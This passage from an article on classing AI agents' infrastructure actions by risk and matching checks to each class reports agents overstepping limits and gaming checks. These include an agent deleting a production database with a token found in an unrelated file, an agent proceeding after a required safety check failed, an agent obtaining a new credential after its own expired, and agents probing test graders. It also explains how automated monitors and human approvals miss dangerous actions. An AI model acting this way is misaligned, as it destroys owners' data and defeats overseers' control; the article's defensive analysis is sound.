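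Most of the flags concern cheating on the test, which does no damage to infrastructure. The other five more closely resemble the PocketOS deletion, since in each the agent removed an obstacle with a much broader action than the problem required. In the first destructive example, deleting one copy of the data may be irreversible even though the database, Cassandra, stores copies on several machines. Some of the Cassandra tasks involved copies that disagreed or machines that had lost contact, and in those cases the deleted copy may be the only one with the right data.

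The flags cover 0.16% of commands but 3.1% of attempts. Attempts average 32 commands, so if flags occurred independently, about 5% of attempts would have at least one. The real figure is lower because the flags cluster, with 19 of the 27 coming from grader probing on a single task.

Gao and colleagues warn that the absence of a flag doesn't show that an agent was safe. The reviewing model can miss things, and some combinations have very few logs, in one case for only one of 36 attempts. In one of their tasks, for example, agents had to recover a damaged database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Opening the database could trigger the merge and discard the pages needed for the repair. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake, but only two combinations have flags for destructive file operations. The agents were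 trying to diagnose the problem, and a table that classes commands by name would probably have put their commands in class 1.

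## Which checks each risk class should require

A company that has sorted actions into risk classes still has to decide which checks each class must pass. The argument for asking more of the higher classes has three premises:

1. Checking costs time and money.
2. Possible losses differ by orders of magnitude.
3. Somebody can work out the class before the action runs.

If these premises hold, giving every action the same checks means checking small risks too much or large ones too little. Few people would dispute the first two premises, since a schema check takes a second and a careful review can take an hour, while a mistaken restart might cost \$200 and a mistaken deletion \$500,000. The third is the weak one, because the call that deleted PocketOS's database contained none of the facts that put it in class 4. Scaling checks to risk therefore works only if a missing fact moves an action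 into a higher class.

### Requirements for the four classes

Like the classes themselves, these requirements are an illustration and not an industry standard:

| Check | Class 1: read only | Class 2: reversible and contained | Class 3: reversible, but wide or costly | Class 4: irreversible, or alters access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Policy check | yes | yes | yes | yes |
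| Request dry run, for API calls | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Change preview, for configuration files | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Human approval | no | no | one person | two people, including the owner of the data or system |
| Tested rollback | no | no | yes | for any part that someone could undo |
| Staged execution | no | no | yes | yes, with a waiting period if possible |

Reads get the two checks that take the least effort because some commands that look like reads print passwords, and a policy check can block them. From class 2 upwards, actions change something, so the company needs to check against the live system whether the provider would accept the change and what it would alter. A reviewer would add little in class 2, since a colleague can fix a mistaken restart in minutes.

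In class 3, many customers could notice a mistake before anyone reverses it, so the company needs a person who knows how customers use the system and a tested rollback. Staged execution means making the change in small steps and measuring the effect of each, so a mistake reaches a few customers before it reaches all of them.

A rollback can't restore data that a class 4 change has deleted, or take back what strangers have already read, so the protection has to come before the change. The second approver should be the person who would suffer the loss. A waiting period makes part of the action reversible. For example, a company can switch off an old server two weeks before deleting it and see whether anyone complains.

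### When a required dry run doesn't exist

Some calls have no dry run, and sometimes the service behind a check is down. In both cases the company should treat the requirement as unmet. Microsoft describes a run in which Azure SRE Agent was instructed to run five safety checks before deallocating virtual machines, which stops them and releases their hardware. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

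A temporary copy of the system is the best substitute for a missing dry run. Databases offer a cheaper one, because many can run a command inside a transaction and then discard the result:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2020-01-01';
-- the database reports: DELETE 18204
ROLLBACK;
```

If the agent expected to delete about 2,000 old orders, the count of 18,204 reveals a mistake, and the last line restores every row. The rehearsal can still delay other programs that need those rows. It also can't undo effects outside the database, such as an email that the deletion triggers.

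A language model's prediction is a poor substitute for a dry run. In the coding tutorial *dry run*, an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated how irreversible several actions would be on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave 2 to adding a line to a personal notes file and 1 to emailing 50 customers, though nobody can unsend an email. One short demonstration doesn't show how often models make such errors, but a predicted result lacks the information from the live system that makes a dry run useful.

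If no substitute is available, a class 2 action should require human approval, as class 3 actions do. For class 4, a person can perform the action instead of the agent. According to AWS documentation quoted by Takayama, AWS refuses deletions because operators should delete resources themselves, with their own credentials.

### What a check is worth

A check saves money when it stops a harmful error that would otherwise have gone through. Let $p$ be the probability that an action contains such an error, $m$ the share of errors that earlier checks have missed, $c$ the share of those that this check catches, and $L$ the loss from one error. The expected saving per action is

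$$p \times m \times c \times L$$

A check is worth running if the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of actions contain a harmful error. An automatic check costs \$2 and catches 60% of these errors. A later human review costs \$100 and catches 80% of the errors that remain.

| Check | Cost | Expected saving if the loss is \$500 | Expected saving if the loss is \$2 million |
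|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | \$2 | 0.01 × 0.6 × \$500 = \$3 | \$12,000 |
| Human review | \$100 | 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.8 × \$500 = \$1.60 | \$6,400 |

The automatic check is worth its cost in both cases, but the review is worth its cost only for the larger loss. The automatic check breaks even at a loss of about \$333, and the review at about \$31,250. A more reliable agent would raise both break-even points, but for a loss of \$2 million, the review would still be worth its cost until the agent made fewer than one harmful error in 6,400 actions.

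The cost of a check should include its false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangerous actions in the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a language model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of a person. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary use. A slower second stage, which rechecks blocked actions, cut this to 0.4%, but the share of real dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of only 52. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. If each one instead took \$20 of an engineer's time, false alarms would cost an average of \$1.70 per harmless action with the first stage alone and \$0.08 with both stages.

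### When one false fact misleads both checks

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches errors the automatic check missed as often as any others. Suppose instead that 30 of every 40 missed errors come from a false tag, such as "test" on a production disk, and that the reviewer sees the same tag. The reviewer then catches none of those 30 and 80% of the other 10, for a total of 8 out of 40. At a loss of \$2 million, the expected saving falls from \$6,400 to \$1,600, and the break-even loss rises from \$31,250 to \$125,000. If all 40 errors came from the tag, the review would save nothing.

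An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) allows a rough measurement of this overlap. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases and auto mode blocked it in 937. Only six of the commands that auto mode allowed were blocked by a tester:

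| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5.2% of those that auto mode missed, perhaps because those were harder to recognise as dangerous. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of all the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A reviewer's overall catch rate can therefore overstate how much the review adds to an automated check.

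A second check adds more if it uses different facts from the first. For the disk in the cost-cutting plan, a reviewer could ask the owner what the disk holds instead of rereading its tag. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's judge so that they can't sway its decision. It also hides the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. Without that output, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it.

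### Approval by habit

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, far below the hypothetical reviewer who catches 80% of errors. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. The planted commands are better evidence of carelessness, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an engineer guarding a production database might be more careful. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative, so it has a reason to want people to use it.

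The objection is still serious. With a catch rate of 5%, reviewing an action that could lose \$2 million saves \$400 instead of \$6,400, and a \$100 review of an action that could lose \$500,000 only breaks even. A reflexive click costs far less than \$100, but a company that relies on it may believe it has bought a careful review.

Systems should ask for approval less often, and each request should cover a whole change and its effects. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect preference rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and six are in class 3 or 4, people need to answer only six requests.

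Auto mode's results support using an automatic reviewer in class 2, but not removing people from the higher classes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

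### Emergencies

Suppose that an outage costs \$1,000 a minute and a review prolongs it by ten minutes, so the review costs \$10,100 in all. Suppose also that people and agents make more mistakes under pressure, which raises the chance of a harmful error to 5%. With the same catch rates as before, the review prevents an average loss of \$3,200 if a mistake would cost \$200,000, and \$32,000 if it would cost \$2 million. It therefore makes sense to skip the review in the first case and keep it in the second.

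Automatic checks take seconds, so an emergency is rarely a reason to drop them. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 after changes that spread almost instantly across its network. According to InfoQ (2026), the changes were meant to improve security or bot detection. The first outage disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* quotes Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, as saying that even data for responding rapidly to threats needs health checks and quick rollback.

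Companies can do much of the human review in advance by approving standard procedures for likely emergencies. For other emergencies, they need a "break glass" procedure, which gives someone extra access in a crisis. Microsoft lets customers of Azure SRE Agent give an on-call engineer a temporary override that applies to one conversation. Someone should review each use afterwards, or people will start using the procedure routinely. The procedure also has to work during the outage. If the approval service runs on the cluster that has failed, nobody can approve the repair. Removing such circular dependencies was part of Cloudflare's response to the outages.

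### The case for checking everything strictly

Uniform strict checking doesn't depend on the weak third premise. If every change gets the full set of checks, nobody can put an action in the wrong class, and an agent can't avoid checks by splitting a large change into small ones. The rule is simple enough for people to remember and auditors to test. It also covers changes that look harmless but can do great damage, such as the one-line database edit in the cost-cutting plan and the changes behind Cloudflare's outages.

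Cloudflare already rolled out new software in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback, but it exempted some configuration changes, in effect putting them in a lower risk class. It responded by requiring controlled rollouts for any configuration change that spreads to its network. It has since finished the wider repair programme, which it says would have prevented both outages. Cloudflare's experienced engineers had allowed the exemption even though, as a defender of scaling checks to risk could argue, a change that reaches hundreds of data centres belongs in class 3 because of its blast radius.

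The argument is convincing for automatic checks. They take little effort to run, repeated use doesn't make them less reliable, and a misclassified action still has to pass them. A company that can automate dry runs, previews and staged rollouts should require them for every change they support, including changes in class 2.

Human attention is different, because each extra request can make the next review worse. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a month, of which five could each lose \$2 million and the rest \$500. With the same illustrative figures:

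| Who reviews what | Cost of reviews | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| People review the five large risks | \$500 | \$32,000 |
| People review all 1,000 changes, catching 80% | \$100,000 | \$33,592 |
| People review all 1,000 changes, catching 40% because of fatigue | \$100,000 | \$16,796 |

Reviewing everything would cost 200 times as much as reviewing only the five large risks. If it also halved the reviewers' catch rate, it would prevent only about half as much loss. These figures assume that the company has identified all five large risks. Missing one would reduce the savings by \$6,400, so reviewing everything becomes the better choice only if misclassification is common.

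### When the low classes become the easy route

If class 2 needs no approval and class 3 does, people and agents have a reason to get their actions classified as class 2. Claude Code users already behave similarly. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or call a provider. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

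Vendor advice can add to the problem. Microsoft advises customers to watch Azure SRE Agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. This is sensible if people examine the proposals, but almost every pattern will qualify to run unattended if they approve 97% of everything by habit.

Several rules make the easy route harder to use:

- Class an action by its effect. Auto mode ignores users' broadest rules for this reason, and judges the command that a program would run.
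- Keep running totals, so that the fortieth restart in an hour needs approval even if each restart is in class 2.
- Have someone inspect a random sample of low-class actions, and reclassify any kind that turns out to be more harmful than expected.
- Put edits to the classification table in class 4, because they change what the agent can do without approval.

The agent shouldn't decide when it needs permission. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, assigns that decision to the system's designers or operators.

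### Making the requirements binding

A required check is enforced only if the component that executes changes accepts nothing but the approved plan and the agent has no other credentials that could make the same change.

To meet the first condition, a company can tie each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the plan's contents. Changing a single character of the plan changes the hash:

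```text
approval
    plan_hash     9c41e7...
    class         3
    approver      head of the shop team
    expires       14:30

execute only if
    the hash of the submitted plan is 9c41e7...
    the plan has passed every check for class 3
    the approval has not expired
    the live system still matches the facts in the approval
```

The last two lines guard against changes after the approval. Hashing works for a saved Terraform plan or a list of API calls. For a script, whose calls may not be known in advance, the execution component has to check each call as the script makes it. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes an approval for a single call, which resumes that paused call by the agent.

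The second condition is harder to meet, because credentials turn up in unexpected places. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file. Microsoft reports that during an early test, Azure SRE Agent obtained a new credential after the one it was given expired. Microsoft now runs the agent's code in an isolated virtual machine that never contains real credentials. When a tool needs to log in, it receives a placeholder, which a proxy outside the machine swaps for a short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for a single tool call, destination and operation, so it is useless if the agent copies it.

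Isolation also has to cover every route to the same effect. Microsoft found and closed a gap that let an action blocked in one tool go through another channel. A company can test for such gaps by giving the agent a harmless but forbidden task, such as deleting an empty test disk, and checking whether it succeeds by any route. AWS allows only read-only calls from the sandbox where its operations agent runs code during an investigation. Changes go through a separate process, which records the approving operator in the account's activity log.

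### What governments and vendors now require

The five countries' agencies recommend classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For moderate stakes, they want more than one agent to approve an action. For high stakes, they want a person to approve it as well. They mention human checkpoints for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records, and want a human to review any request to delete logs. In the same document, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most of class 3 and all of class 4. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was slightly less strict in July, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and then expand.

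Approval by several agents may not catch errors in the facts they share. Two agents that read the same false tag can agree and both be wrong. Confirming critical outputs against multiple sources, as the agencies advise, addresses this problem better than a second vote does.

Vendors have chosen different boundaries:

| Who sets the rule | Reads | Ordinary changes | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries' agencies | not a specific rule | several agents approve moderate stakes | a person also approves high stakes |
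| AWS, operations agent | on by default | off by default, then an operator approves each one | refused, even with approval |
| Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent | run alone | wait for approval, except in autonomous mode | blocked |
| Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode | run alone | a model judges the riskier ones | a model judges them and aims to block destructive ones |

AWS comes close to checking every change the same way, since an operator must approve even a trivial one. This is simple and makes someone accountable for each change, but operators may start approving out of habit, as Anthropic measured. Microsoft criticises its own boundary for treating every change alike. It is building a separate guard that scores each action on the operation, the target and the evidence behind it. Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, and the rest would stop for review. Microsoft describes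 this as the least settled part of its design.

The risk class should set the minimum checks, and a human should also review the plan if the agent lacks evidence that the action is needed. Restarting one of six servers is in class 2 whether or not the server has a fault, but an agent that can't show the server stopped responding has no good reason to restart it.

### The outcome of the cost-cutting plan

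The agent submits its three steps together, and the company's system applies the requirements to each.

| Step | Class | What the automatic checks find | What people add | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the service from six copies to two | 3 | The manifest is valid, and the dry run returns two copies | The service needs at least five copies at peak | Revised |
| Delete the 500 GB disk | 4 | The disk has no environment tag, so a policy that denies by default refuses the deletion | The disk holds the only backup of the orders | Refused |
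| Halve the database's storage | 4 | The preview shows that Terraform would replace the server | The company can't lose its orders | Withdrawn |

For the first step, the agent offers to keep five copies. The shop's team objects that if one of the five failed at the busiest hour, the other four could handle only 800 of the 900 requests arriving each second. But overnight traffic never exceeds 300 requests per second, so three copies would be enough then, even if one failed. The team approves six copies by day and three by night. This is a new plan, so it goes through the checks again.

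On the first night, the system removes one copy at a time and monitors the error rate for ten minutes after each removal. The team has already rehearsed going back to six copies. The team also confirms that the cluster switches off machines it no longer needs, because otherwise the company would pay for the same number of machines while running fewer copies.

The policy check stops the disk deletion before anyone has to review it. When the agent asks for a tag and an approved change request, the disk's owner explains what the disk holds, because the owner is one of the two required approvers.

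The agent withdraws the database edit because Azure can't shrink the storage in place. If the saving is large enough, the company can create a smaller server, copy the orders to it, test it and switch over, keeping the old server for a few weeks. That would be a separate plan with its own approvals.

The company also asks the agent to copy the backup to a second location, and an engineer restores the copy to a test database. Deleting the disk then drops to class 3. If the disk costs \$40 a month and storing the copy costs \$25, deleting the disk would save a net \$15 a month. The owner decides to keep both.
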